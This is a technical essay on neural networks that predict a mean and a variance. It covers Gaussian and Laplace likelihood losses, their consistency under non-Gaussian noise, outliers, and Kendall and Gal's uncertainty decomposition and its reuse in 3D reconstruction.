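Statisticians who evaluate forecasts know twice this loss as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) derives the same expectation for any pair of predicted and true distributions with finite variance. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) gives the penalty for a wrong prediction, which in terms of the Gaussian loss is

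$$\frac12\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{v} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{v} + \frac{(\mu-m)^2}{v}\right].$$

The part that contains $\sigma^2/v$ is zero when $v=\sigma^2$ and positive otherwise, and the last term is zero only when $m=\mu$.

Suppose the labels are waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so short waits are the most common and longer ones are steadily rarer. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the variance is 100. The expected loss is lowest at $m=10$ and $v=100$, where it is 2.80. A network that predicted the median wait of 6.9 minutes instead would do best with a variance of 109, and its loss would still be 0.045 higher.

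A network's expected loss is an average over inputs, and a network that can output $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ everywhere minimises it by doing so. Training instead minimises the average loss over a finite set of labels. Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault (2017), in *Consistent Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, set out what is needed to close this gap. The training average has to approach the expected loss uniformly, meaning for all parameter settings at the same time.

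A network flexible enough to pass exactly through a training label violates this requirement, because its training loss then has no lower limit. Early stopping and held-out data therefore help make the old result relevant to networks, whatever the shape of the noise. The econometric proofs are also about models with relatively few parameters and a known formula. The calculation of the expected loss applies unchanged to a network, but the proofs don't guarantee that training will find the minimum.

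### What the network has to be able to represent

Econometricians call a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true function. Wang, Wooldridge and Xu (2024), in *Improved estimation of dynamic models of conditional means and variances*, restate that the Gaussian fit is consistent only if the mean and variance functions are both correctly specified, but that consistency requires no condition on the skewness or the heaviness of the tails, which may even change with the input. House prices could be skewed upward in one district and downward in the next, and the estimated mean and variance would still converge to the true values.

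Missing inputs do not violate the requirement either, because their effect counts as noise and is part of $\sigma^2(x)$. The requirement fails when the network is too simple to represent the mean or the variance function.

If the mean function is too simple, the variance output absorbs the misfit, as it did for the laser. Lejeune (1997), in *Second order pseudo-maximum likelihood estimation and conditional variance misspecification*, studied the opposite case, asking when the mean stays right although the variance function is wrong. With a normal likelihood, it does so if the mean and the variance have separate parameters, because the $m$ that minimizes the expected loss is $\mu$ for every positive $v$. Ordinary squared error, which uses the same variance everywhere, is the most familiar example.

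The protection can fail when the mean and variance functions share parameters. Suppose a model predicts a house price $m$ and always sets the standard deviation to a tenth of $m$, but prices for one type of house have a mean of 100,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 20,000. Putting $v=(0.1m)^2$ into the expected loss and minimising gives a predicted price of about 102,900 dollars. The model can increase its variance only by increasing its mean, so even with unlimited data, a mean that is 3% too high gives a lower loss than the true mean.

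Sharing hidden units between the mean and variance outputs does no harm in the limit if the network has enough capacity to represent both functions. If it lacks the capacity to represent the variance, errors in the variance can cause errors in the mean. Separate hidden units prevent this, an argument for them that Nix and Weigend did not make.

The normal likelihood is one of few that recover the mean and variance regardless of the noise shape. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for this. For a single numerical label, the logarithm of the assumed density has to take the form

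$$A(m,v) + B(y) + C(m,v)\,y + D(m,v)\,y^2.$$

The term $B(y)$ does not involve the parameters, so it cannot affect the fit. Averaging the other terms over the true distribution requires only the averages of $y$ and $y^2$, which the mean and variance determine. The normal density is the best-known member of this family.

Student's t distribution is a common choice for limiting the influence of outliers, but Wang and colleagues note that if the noise is skewed, a t-likelihood generally converges on the wrong mean and variance. Fiorentini and Sentana (2019), in *Consistent non-Gaussian pseudo maximum likelihood estimators*, explain that the mean and variance are the natural measures of location and scale for the normal distribution but not for others.

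### What a mean and a variance leave out

Even if a network predicts the variance correctly, its intervals can be wrong when the noise is not Gaussian, because the usual method takes the number of standard deviations from the normal distribution. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) uses this method for networks that approximate amplitudes, which physicists compute to predict particle collisions, and notes that the calibration of the intervals depends on the Gaussian assumption.

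For the waiting times, the interval of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 0 to 20 minutes. It contains 86.5% of the waits, compared with 68.3% for a normal distribution, and all the other waits are longer than 20 minutes. The interval of two standard deviations runs from −10 to 30 minutes, so a quarter of it covers impossible negative waits. The normal distribution also underestimates the risk of very long waits. Waits of more than 40 minutes, three standard deviations above the mean, make up 1.8% of the total, about 14 times the 0.135% that the normal distribution predicts. Someone who uses the normal table to find a time that only one wait in a hundred exceeds will get 33 minutes, but about one wait in 28 will exceed it.

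Student's t distribution shows what heavy tails do without any skew. Its tails depend on a number called the degrees of freedom, and a smaller number means heavier tails. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale that makes the variance 1, the density at $z$ is $2/[\pi(1+z^2)^2]$, and the share of labels within $c$ standard deviations is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left[\arctan c + \frac{c}{1+c^2}\right].$$

At $c=1$ this equals $\tfrac12 + 1/\pi$, or 81.8%. The table compares all three distributions at equal variance.

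| Noise | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 68.3% | 95.4% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Exponential | 86.5% | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 81.8% | 95.9% | 1.4% | 0.32% |

With the t distribution, one label in 309 falls more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with about one in 1.7 million with the normal distribution. Near the centre, Gaussian intervals are too wide for both non-Gaussian distributions, even though the same predicted standard deviation gives intervals that are far too narrow in the tails.

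The column for two standard deviations can mislead, because all three distributions nearly agree there. Researchers often test a variance output by reporting the coverage of 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard deviations each way. These intervals would contain 94.8% of labels with exponential noise and 95.7% with the t distribution. On blind test sets, the 95% intervals from the radio network in *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* covered 95.1% of labels and averaged 29.6 decibels wide. This is good evidence that the network's 95% intervals work on average, but it is weak evidence that the noise is normal and would not justify using its 99.9% intervals.

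The only guarantee that holds for every noise shape is weak. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/k^2$ of the labels can lie $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean, which is 25% at two standard deviations and 4% at five.

The problem does not show up in the training loss either. At the true mean and variance, the expected Gaussian loss is $\tfrac12[\log\sigma^2+1]$ whatever the shape of the noise distribution. A network trained on data with exponential noise can therefore end with the same loss as one trained on data with normal noise of the same variance. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecast with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape scores as well as the truth.

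Comparing the Gaussian prediction with a model of the right shape reveals the mismatch. For noise with unit variance, and with the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$ included, the best Gaussian has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.419. A model with the true shape would reach 1.000 on exponential noise and 1.224 on t noise. These gaps come from the Gaussian's shape, so more data cannot narrow them.

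An easier check is to divide each held-out residual by its predicted standard deviation and look at the distribution of the results. The division is needed because normal noise of varying size looks heavy-tailed when pooled. The usual measure of tail weight is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the residuals divided by the square of their variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. In the earlier example of normally distributed Kinect readings at five distances, the pooled raw residuals have a kurtosis of 7.2, which falls to 3 after each is divided by the correct standard deviation.

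Heavy tails should raise coverage within one standard deviation, as the table shows, so they cannot alone explain the laser network's poor coverage. But if the noise followed a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the predicted standard deviations were 39% too small, coverage would be 63.1% within one standard deviation and 87.5% within two, almost exactly the observed shares.

### Two peaks

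A mean and variance are least informative when the labels cluster around two separate values. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a test in which the label lies near $-x^3$ with probability 0.3 and near $x^3$ with probability 0.7, with normal noise of standard deviation 3 around each value.

At $x=3$ the peaks are at −27 and 27, and the overall mean is 10.8. The variance is about 621, of which 9 comes from the noise and $0.3\times0.7\times54^2$ from the distance between the peaks, so the standard deviation is about 25. (The paper prints a much smaller coefficient for the second part, which does not follow from its set-up.) A perfectly trained Gaussian network would predict this mean and variance. Its normal distribution would put 16% of the labels within 5 units of the mean, but fewer than one in 10,000 fall there.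 Methods that cannot estimate the separate means and standard deviations failed to recover the two peaks in the paper's experiment.

Something similar can happen to the depth network at the edge of a table, if the photograph does not show whether a pixel belongs to the table or to the wall behind it. The predicted mean then lies between the two, where there is no surface. This prediction minimizes the expected squared error, but a robot that reaches to that depth will grasp nothing.

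### Corrupted labels

Many data sets mix mostly good labels with a few very bad ones. Suppose that 95% of the labels have noise of variance 1 and the remaining 5%, perhaps because of typing errors, have noise of variance 100. Both kinds are normal and centred on the truth. The total variance is

$$0.95\times 1 + 0.05\times 100 = 5.95.$$

Minimizing the Gaussian loss gives this variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.44, so the intervals are about 2.4 times too wide for the clean labels. The two-standard-deviation interval contains nearly all of the clean labels but only 37% of the corrupted ones.

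The variance of 5.95 is correct if future labels will contain the same share of bad ones as the training data, and the interval of two standard deviations then covers 96.9% of them. If only the training data is corrupted, 5.95 is too large, because the user cares about the variance of the clean labels, which is 1. The loss gives the same variance in both cases because the training labels are identical.

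The mean is still correct here because the bad labels are centred on the true value, but bad labels often are not. Suppose a software fault records 5% of the Kinect's readings of a wall 5 metres away as zero. The average label is then 4.75 metres, and the standard deviation rises from 36 millimetres to about 1.09 metres. Both values correctly describe the recorded labels, but neither helps to find the wall. The problem is bias in the labels rather than the normal assumption, so squared error would give the same wrong mean.

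### How one outlier moves the outputs

If the network predicts a variance of $v=1$ for a label with residual $r=10$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\log v$, $\tfrac12(1-r^2/v)$, is −49.5, which pushes the variance up. A label with zero residual pushes the variance down, but its derivative is only 0.5, the largest possible value. It therefore takes 99 labels with zero residual to balance the one outlier.

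The derivative for the mean, $-r/v$, is −10 for the same label. It grows in proportion to the residual, whereas the variance derivative grows with the residual's square, so outliers disturb the variance output more than the mean. In *Robust estimation and inference for heavy tailed GARCH*, Hill (2015) attributes the problems that extreme errors cause for Gaussian quasi-maximum likelihood to the same factor, the squared standardised error minus one. Discarding extreme errors beyond a fixed threshold limits their influence but biases the estimate.

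In a network, an outlier's effect on the predicted variance is partly confined to similar inputs, but there may be few of these to average over. Take a group of 50 similar inputs with a true variance of 1. If 49 squared residuals average 1 and the last is 100, the group's average is 2.98, and the predicted standard deviation is 1.73 instead of 1. All 50 inputs then get intervals that are 73% too wide. The weighting by $1/v$ also gives them only a third of the influence they should have on the fitted mean.

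This weighting, sometimes described as protection against bad labels, can protect the mean when the bad labels occur at recognisable inputs. If a depth camera fails mainly on glass, the network can learn to predict a high variance for glass, and the failures will have little effect elsewhere. When the bad labels occur at random, the network cannot use the input to tell them from the good ones. In the corrupted-label example, the best variance prediction is 5.95 everywhere, so every label gets the same weight, as in ordinary squared error. The Gaussian loss then needs 5.7 times as many labels to estimate the mean as well as a method that could identify the corrupted labels and weight them correctly.

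Econometricians call this loss of precision inefficiency. Bollerslev and Wooldridge acknowledged that the Gaussian fit is less efficient than maximum likelihood with the right distribution, and Wang and colleagues try to recover some of the lost efficiency while keeping consistency. Their method uses estimates of the skewness and kurtosis to combine the residuals and squared residuals more effectively, and these estimates need not be right. In their simulations, the method did better than the Gaussian fit when the noise was skewed and about as well when the noise was normal.

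For t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the ordinary average needs twice as many labels as the best estimate of the mean to reach the same accuracy. That is tolerable, but the corresponding factor for the variance is far larger.

### How many labels a variance estimate needs

Suppose the mean is known and we estimate the variance by averaging $n$ squared residuals. The squared residuals themselves vary, with a variance of $(\kappa-1)\sigma^4$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis. The standard error of the estimate, relative to the true variance, is therefore

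$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{n}}.$$

With normal noise, where $\kappa=3$, it takes 200 labels to bring the standard error of the estimated variance down to 10% of the variance. Exponential noise has a kurtosis of 9 and needs 800. The corrupted labels have a kurtosis of 42 and need more than 4,000, even though each label comes from one of two normal distributions with different widths. These counts are for labels at similar inputs, so a network that has to learn a different variance in each of many regions needs that many labels in each region.

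The formula requires the noise to have a finite fourth moment (the average of its fourth power). Fiorentini and Sentana list this among the conditions under which the Gaussian fit converges at the usual rate, where the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. With this noise, the Gaussian loss still has its minimum at the true mean and variance, but the estimates converge much more slowly.

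This happens because a few extreme labels supply a large part of the variance. With this t noise, the 0.32% of labels beyond five standard deviations account for 25% of the variance, compared with less than 0.002% in a normal distribution. Among many separate groups of 100 labels with t noise and a true variance of 1, about 72% contain no label beyond five standard deviations, and their variance estimates average 0.75. The estimates from the other 28% average 1.64. A typical estimate is therefore too low and a minority are much too high, although the average over all the groups is correct.

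Mikosch and Straumann (2006), in *Stable limits of martingale transforms with application to the estimation of GARCH*, calculated how slow the convergence is for GARCH models, a standard tool in finance in which the variance of today's return depends on recent squared returns and recent variances. They assume that the probability of the squared noise exceeding a large value $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, so the noise has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. The error then shrinks roughly as $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$.

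For t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the error shrinks with the cube root of $n$, so reducing it tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many labels, compared with 100 times under the usual rate. The error of the plain average of squared residuals shrinks at the same rate. Berkes and Horváth showed in 2003 that the usual rate cannot be reached for GARCH models if any moment of the noise below the fourth is infinite. *The efficiency of the estimators of the parameters in GARCH processes* presents this result as a limitation of the whole method.

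The estimation errors also stop following a normal distribution, so the usual confidence bands around the parameters are wrong, as Mikosch and Straumann point out. *Inference in ARCH and GARCH models with heavy-tailed errors* adds that the correct distribution of these errors is particularly hard to estimate by standard parametric methods. For a variance network, the spread of results over a few training runs may therefore be a poor guide to the error in the predicted variances. Most training sets lack the rarest extremes, so several networks can agree closely on a variance that is too small.

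### When the variance is infinite

If the tails are heavier still, as in Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom or fewer, the noise has no finite variance for the network to estimate. The expected Gaussian loss is then infinite for every choice of $m$ and $v$, so training has no minimum to approach.

The network will still output a finite variance estimate, because any finite set of labels has a finite average squared residual, but the estimate depends on the size of the training set. With 1 degree of freedom, where the distribution lacks even a mean, ten times as many labels typically give a variance estimate about ten times as large. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* accordingly restricts the Dawid–Sebastiani score to distributions with finite, positive variance.

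Real labels, such as Kinect depths and house prices, are bounded, so every moment is finite and the usual theory applies. But how the estimates behave at the available sample size matters more than whether a moment is infinite in principle. The corrupted labels in the earlier example also have finite moments of every order, yet a variance estimate for them needs about 20 times as many labels as one for normal noise. Mikosch and Straumann call assumptions about the tails of the noise "purely hypothetical" for GARCH models, since nobody knows its distribution. A practical test is to train the variance output on two separate halves of the data. If the predictions differ widely, a few extreme labels may be determining them. Close agreement is less informative, because both halves may lack the same rare extremes.

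## 2017: Kendall and Gal bring the variance output to computer vision

Nix and Weigend tested their network on a one-dimensional toy problem and a recording of a laser. Kendall and Gal put a variance output on deep convolutional networks that make a prediction for every pixel of a photograph, such as the distance to the surface at that pixel or the kind of object it belongs to. They used Nix and Weigend's 1994 loss for regression and added an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, a version for classification, and an argument that the loss improves predictions when some labels are noisy. One NIPS reviewer thought the method was not very novel, since ways of handling each kind of uncertainty already existed, but found the combination valuable.

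### One variance for every pixel

For a photograph with $D$ labelled pixels, let $m_i$ be the predicted depth at pixel $i$, $v_i$ the predicted variance and $r_i = y_i - m_i$ the residual. The loss for the photograph is the Gaussian loss averaged over its pixels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac12\left[\frac{r_i^2}{v_i} + \log v_i\right].$$

The variance output learns by averaging residuals, and a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels supplies 307,200 of them. They help a great deal, but less than 307,200 independent residuals would, because errors at neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. Summing the pixels' losses treats these errors as independent. If a laser scan is slightly misaligned with the photograph, every pixel along the edge of a door has the same fault, and thousands of residuals carry little more information than one.

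A single network computes both outputs and splits in two only in its last part. Nix and Weigend had found that a similar arrangement worked worse than giving the variance its own hidden layer, and another reviewer asked Kendall and Gal whether two independent networks would be better. But when the layers are shared, the variance output adds almost nothing to the 150 milliseconds their network takes for an image of this size.

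Kendall and Gal have the network output the logarithm of the variance, $s_i = \log v_i$, so that the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac12\left[e^{-s_i}\,r_i^2 + s_i\right].$$

Mathematically, this is the same as Nix and Weigend's exponential unit, which also keeps the variance positive, but the code doesn't have to compute the variance and then divide by it. The loss can still be huge. If the network outputs $s_i=-20$ for a pixel with a residual of 1, the first term is about 243 million.

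### Loss attenuation

Nix and Weigend described the factor $1/v$ in the gradient as weighted regression. Kendall and Gal call its effect learned loss attenuation and emphasize it more.

If the predicted depth differs from the sensor's measurement by 2 metres on a window pane, because the sensor measured the garden behind it, and by 0.1 metres on the wall beside it, then under squared error the window pixel pulls on the predicted depth 20 times as hard as the wall pixel. If the network has also learned to predict a standard deviation of 2 metres for glass and 0.1 metres for walls, the pull is the error divided by the variance, $r/v$. This is 0.5 for the window and 10 for the wall, so the wall pixel pulls 20 times as hard as the window pixel.

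The log-variance term penalizes predicting high noise everywhere. For a wall pixel with a residual of 0.1 metres, predicting a standard deviation of 2 metres instead of 0.1 metres raises the loss by 2.5.

Kendall and Gal compare the result to "an intelligent robust regression function", where "robust" means that it limits the influence of outliers. They stress that the weighting follows from the probabilistic model and is not ad hoc. They conclude from this that the network can learn to reduce the effect of wrong labels.

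As with corrupted labels, the conclusion depends on the network being able to tell from the input that a label is likely to be bad. With photographs, it often can. In Kendall and Gal's depth maps, the predicted noise was higher for distant points, for reflective surfaces and along the outlines where one object hides another, all common sources of error in depth estimation. Kendall and Gal showed better accuracy on standard benchmarks but ran no test with deliberately corrupted labels. The same weighting can also stall the training of the mean, a problem that later researchers studied closely.

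### Monte Carlo dropout for epistemic uncertainty

The variance output covers only aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal take a Bayesian approach, as Bishop and Qazaz did, and treat the network's weights as uncertain. The prediction is an average over all the settings of the weights that fit the training data reasonably well. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network.

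Kendall and Gal approximate the distribution over weights with dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step to limit overfitting, then uses all the units for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off at random during prediction, so each run through the network drops different units. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had argued in earlier work that these runs behave approximately like draws from the distribution over weights. Where the runs give similar predictions, epistemic uncertainty is low. Kendall and Gal drop units with probability 0.2 after every convolutional layer and run the network 50 times per image.

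Let run $t$ of $T$ give a predicted mean $m_t$ and a predicted variance $v_t$. The variance of the label is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t} m_t^2 - \Big(\frac1T\sum_{t} m_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t} v_t}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The first part is the variance of the predicted means, and the second is the average of the predicted variances. They add by the law of total variance. If we produce a label by choosing one of the sampled networks at random and drawing from the distribution it predicts, the label varies both because the networks predict different means and because each network predicts noise around its own mean.

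For example, let three sampled networks look at the same pixel of a wall about 5 metres away.

| Sampled network | Predicted depth | Predicted standard deviation | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,960 mm | 30 mm | 900 mm² |
| 2 | 5,000 mm | 36 mm | 1,296 mm² |
| 3 | 5,070 mm | 42 mm | 1,764 mm² |

The average predicted depth is 5,010 millimetres, and the three predictions differ from it by −50, −10 and 60. The epistemic variance is the average of the squared differences, 2,067. The aleatoric variance is the average of the last column, 1,320. The total variance is 3,387, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 58 millimetres, although no single network predicted a standard deviation above 42.

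Training on many more photographs of similar walls should bring the three depths closer together and shrink the first number, while the second should stay near 1,320. Three draws are too few in practice, because the factor $(N-1)/N$ from Bishop and Qazaz's simple case also applies to the variance of the means. The factor is 2/3 with three independent draws and 49/50 with 50.

Kendall and Gal report that the 50 runs often make their network 50 times slower, increasing its run time from 150 milliseconds to 7.5 seconds. They describe estimating epistemic uncertainty in real time as an open problem.

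### Noise on the scores of a classifier

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities already vary with the input, so one pixel can be 55% road and 45% pavement and another 99% road. Kendall and Gal add more uncertainty by adding Gaussian noise to the logits before the softmax.

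For every pixel, the network outputs a logit $f_c$ and a noise standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for each class $c$. The loss for the pixel takes four steps:

1. For each class, draw a random number from the standard normal distribution, multiply it by $\sigma_c$ and add it to $f_c$.
2. Apply the softmax to the noisy logits and note the probability of the correct class.
3. Repeat this $T$ times and average the noted probabilities.
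4. Take the negative logarithm of the average.

In one line, with $c$ now the correct class and $\varepsilon_t$ the random numbers of draw $t$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f+\sigma\,\varepsilon_t\big)_c .$$

(Kendall and Gal print it without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise.) The sampling is necessary because the average has no known exact formula. It adds little computation, because the network runs only once and the code redraws only the noise on the logits.

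An example with two classes shows how this attenuates the loss. Suppose the label is "pavement" but the logit for "road" is higher by 4. Without noise, pavement gets a probability of 1.8%, and the loss is 4.02. Now let the noise change the difference between the logits by −3, 0 and +3 in three draws. The probability of pavement is then 0.09%, 1.8% and 26.9%. The average is 9.6%, which reduces the loss to 2.34. If the label is "road" instead, the same noise raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.10. High noise therefore lowers the average loss only at pixels where the network and the labels often disagree.

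The average has to come before the logarithm. Taking the logarithm of each probability first and then averaging would give a loss of 4.11 in the first case, higher than the loss without noise. Noise with an average of zero can never lower that version of the loss, so the network would learn to predict no noise.

### The depth experiments use absolute error

The regression formulas above all assume Gaussian noise, and Kendall and Gal's conference poster also gives the loss with squared residuals. Their depth results, however, come from a loss derived from a Laplace distribution. In the experiments section, they explain that they chose it because, in their experience, absolute error typically does better than squared error for regression in computer vision. They do not write out the formula or report a comparison of the two losses, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

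The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its density, with centre $m$ and scale $b$, is

$$p(y\mid m,b) = \frac{1}{2b}\exp\left(-\frac{|y-m|}{b}\right).$$

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant $\log 2$ gives the loss for one pixel. With $s=\log b$ as the network's output it is

$$\frac{|r|}{b} + \log b = e^{-s}\,|r| + s.$$

For a single residual, this loss is smallest at $b=|r|$, and for a group of similar pixels it is smallest when $b$ is the average absolute residual. The variance of a Laplace distribution is $2b^2$, so $2b^2$ must replace $v_t$ in the formula for total variance when this loss is combined with dropout. With this loss, the network's depth output estimates the median of the labels instead of their mean, and the two can differ when the noise is skewed.

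Outliers have much less influence than under the Gaussian loss. The gradient with respect to the predicted depth has magnitude $1/b$ whatever the size of the residual. For a residual of 10 and a predicted scale of 1, the magnitude is 1, compared with 10 for the Gaussian loss with a predicted variance of 1. The derivative with respect to the logarithm of the scale is −9, compared with −99 for the logarithm of the standard deviation in the Gaussian loss. Kendall and Gal's depth network therefore has two protections against bad labels, the learned weight and the absolute error, and the published results do not measure their effects separately.

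### What the variance output did for accuracy

Kendall and Gal used a version of DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, with 103 layers and 9.4 million weights. For segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel, they used CamVid, a set of road scenes with 367 training images, 233 test images and 11 classes. They also used NYUv2, a harder set of 1,449 indoor images with 40 classes, with the DeepLab network as the baseline. The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it is the number of pixels assigned to the class in both the prediction and the label, divided by the number assigned to it in at least one of them. These values are then averaged over the classes.

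The main depth test was Make3D, which has 400 training and 134 test images with depths from a laser scanner. Relative error is the average ratio of absolute error to true depth. Root-mean-square (RMS) error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Model | CamVid IoU | NYUv2 IoU | Make3D relative error | Make3D RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 m |
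| With aleatoric uncertainty | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 m |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 m |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 m |

The segmentation gains are small. On CamVid, modeling both kinds of uncertainty gained Kendall and Gal 0.4 points over their baseline. That is only twice the 0.2 points by which their implementation of the baseline beat the published result for the same architecture. They report no spread over repeated training runs. Modeling aleatoric uncertainty helped more than modeling epistemic uncertainty on both segmentation datasets, which they take as a sign that epistemic uncertainty matters less when there is plenty of data.

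On Make3D, the variance output reduced the relative error by 11% but did not improve the RMS error, which rose by 4% to 4.08 with both kinds of uncertainty. Attenuation probably explains why the two measures differ. An error of 1 metre adds 2% to the relative error of a tree 50 metres away, but 50% to that of a bush 2 metres away. The RMS error weights both equally, so the large errors at far points dominate it. Since the network predicts more noise for distant points, the loss gives them less weight, which improves the predictions close to the camera and neglects the rest. This benefits a robot arm but may not benefit a car on a motorway. Kendall and Gal do not discuss the increase in RMS error.

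On the depth version of NYUv2, modelling both kinds of uncertainty gave the lowest relative error, 0.110, compared with 0.112 for aleatoric alone and 0.114 for epistemic alone.

### Less data and unfamiliar images

By definition, only epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. Kendall and Gal tested this by training depth networks on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D. They then ran some of these networks on NYUv2, which has photographs of rooms instead of outdoor scenes. The variances in the table are averages over all test pixels.

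| Trained on | Tested on | RMS error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |

With four times the training data, the epistemic variance fell by almost two thirds and the aleatoric variance hardly changed. When the network trained on the full dataset was tested on indoor photographs, its epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while its aleatoric variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461.

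The second result concerns the limits of using a variance output alone. Training fits the predicted noise only on images like those in the training set, so nothing guarantees that the prediction is accurate on other images. Kendall and Gal open their paper with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations unlike those in the training data.

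In classification, by contrast, aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 on CamVid to 0.264 on NYUv2. Kendall and Gal measured it there by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when several classes get similar probabilities. One of their reviewers noticed the contrast with regression and asked for an explanation. The paper still states that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar data, which its regression results support but its classification results contradict.

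Another of their findings makes the two kinds of uncertainty harder to distinguish. When they discarded the pixels with the highest predicted uncertainty, accuracy on the remaining pixels rose, and the accuracy curves were almost the same for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their explanation is that when a model includes only one kind, that kind partly makes up for the missing one.

The predicted variances also appear much too small. On Make3D itself the two add up to about 3.3, while the square of the RMS error is 15. If both figures are in square metres, the predicted standard deviation is 1.8 metres, less than half the typical error of 3.9 metres. Kendall and Gal's calibration plots do show an improvement over models without either kind of uncertainty.

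### The same loss in 3D reconstruction

The Laplace version of the loss became standard in a field that barely existed in 2017. Feed-forward 3D reconstruction means computing the geometry of a scene from photographs in one run of a network, without the step-by-step optimisation of older methods. Wang, Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *DUSt3R*, trained a network that takes two photographs and returns a 3D point for every pixel, together with a confidence $C_i$. With $d_i$ for the distance between the predicted and the true point, their loss is

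$$\sum_i \big(C_i\,d_i - \alpha\log C_i\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Their reason for it is that some points are ill-defined, for instance in the sky or on translucent objects, and others are simply harder to predict.

If the network predicts only a depth, so that $d_i=|r_i|$, this is the Laplace loss in another notation. Substituting $C_i=\alpha/b_i$ gives

$$\alpha\left[\frac{|r_i|}{b_i}+\log b_i\right]-\alpha\log\alpha,$$

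which is the Laplace loss times a constant, plus another constant. A high confidence means a small scale $b$. The best confidence for a group of pixels that the network cannot tell apart is $\alpha$ divided by their average error, as Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, derive. DUSt3R's authors credit the form of the loss to an earlier network called ConfNet, but Deng and colleagues identify the weighting with Kendall and Gal's loss attenuation.

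For 3D points, the assumed noise shape is less definite. If the distance $d_i$ is modeled directly, the loss is the likelihood of an exponential distribution. If the three coordinates are modeled instead, with a density that falls off exponentially in every direction, the distance follows a gamma distribution, which is less spread out relative to its average. Both give the same training loss up to constants, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. Yet the distance that should contain 90% of the errors is 2.3 times the average error under the exponential distribution and 1.8 times under the gamma. Deng and colleagues avoid the choice by fitting the shape of the distribution to measured errors.

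DUSt3R's confidence also has a lower limit. The network outputs a number $x$ for each pixel, and the pixel's error is weighted by the confidence $C=1+e^x$, which is always greater than 1. The loss therefore contains the ordinary regression loss plus a weighted one. According to the DUSt3R paper, this forces the network to extrapolate in difficult areas, such as those that only one photograph shows. DUSt3R measures distances in units of the average distance in the scene, and the usual value of $\alpha$ is 0.2. In a room where that average is 3 metres, a pixel with an expected error of 1.5 metres has a normalised error of 0.5. The loss would be lowest at a confidence of 0.4, but the confidence can't go that low, so the network keeps it just above 1. A pixel with an expected error of 1.5 centimetres gets a confidence of 40. The largest average error that the confidence can express in this room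 is 60 centimetres.

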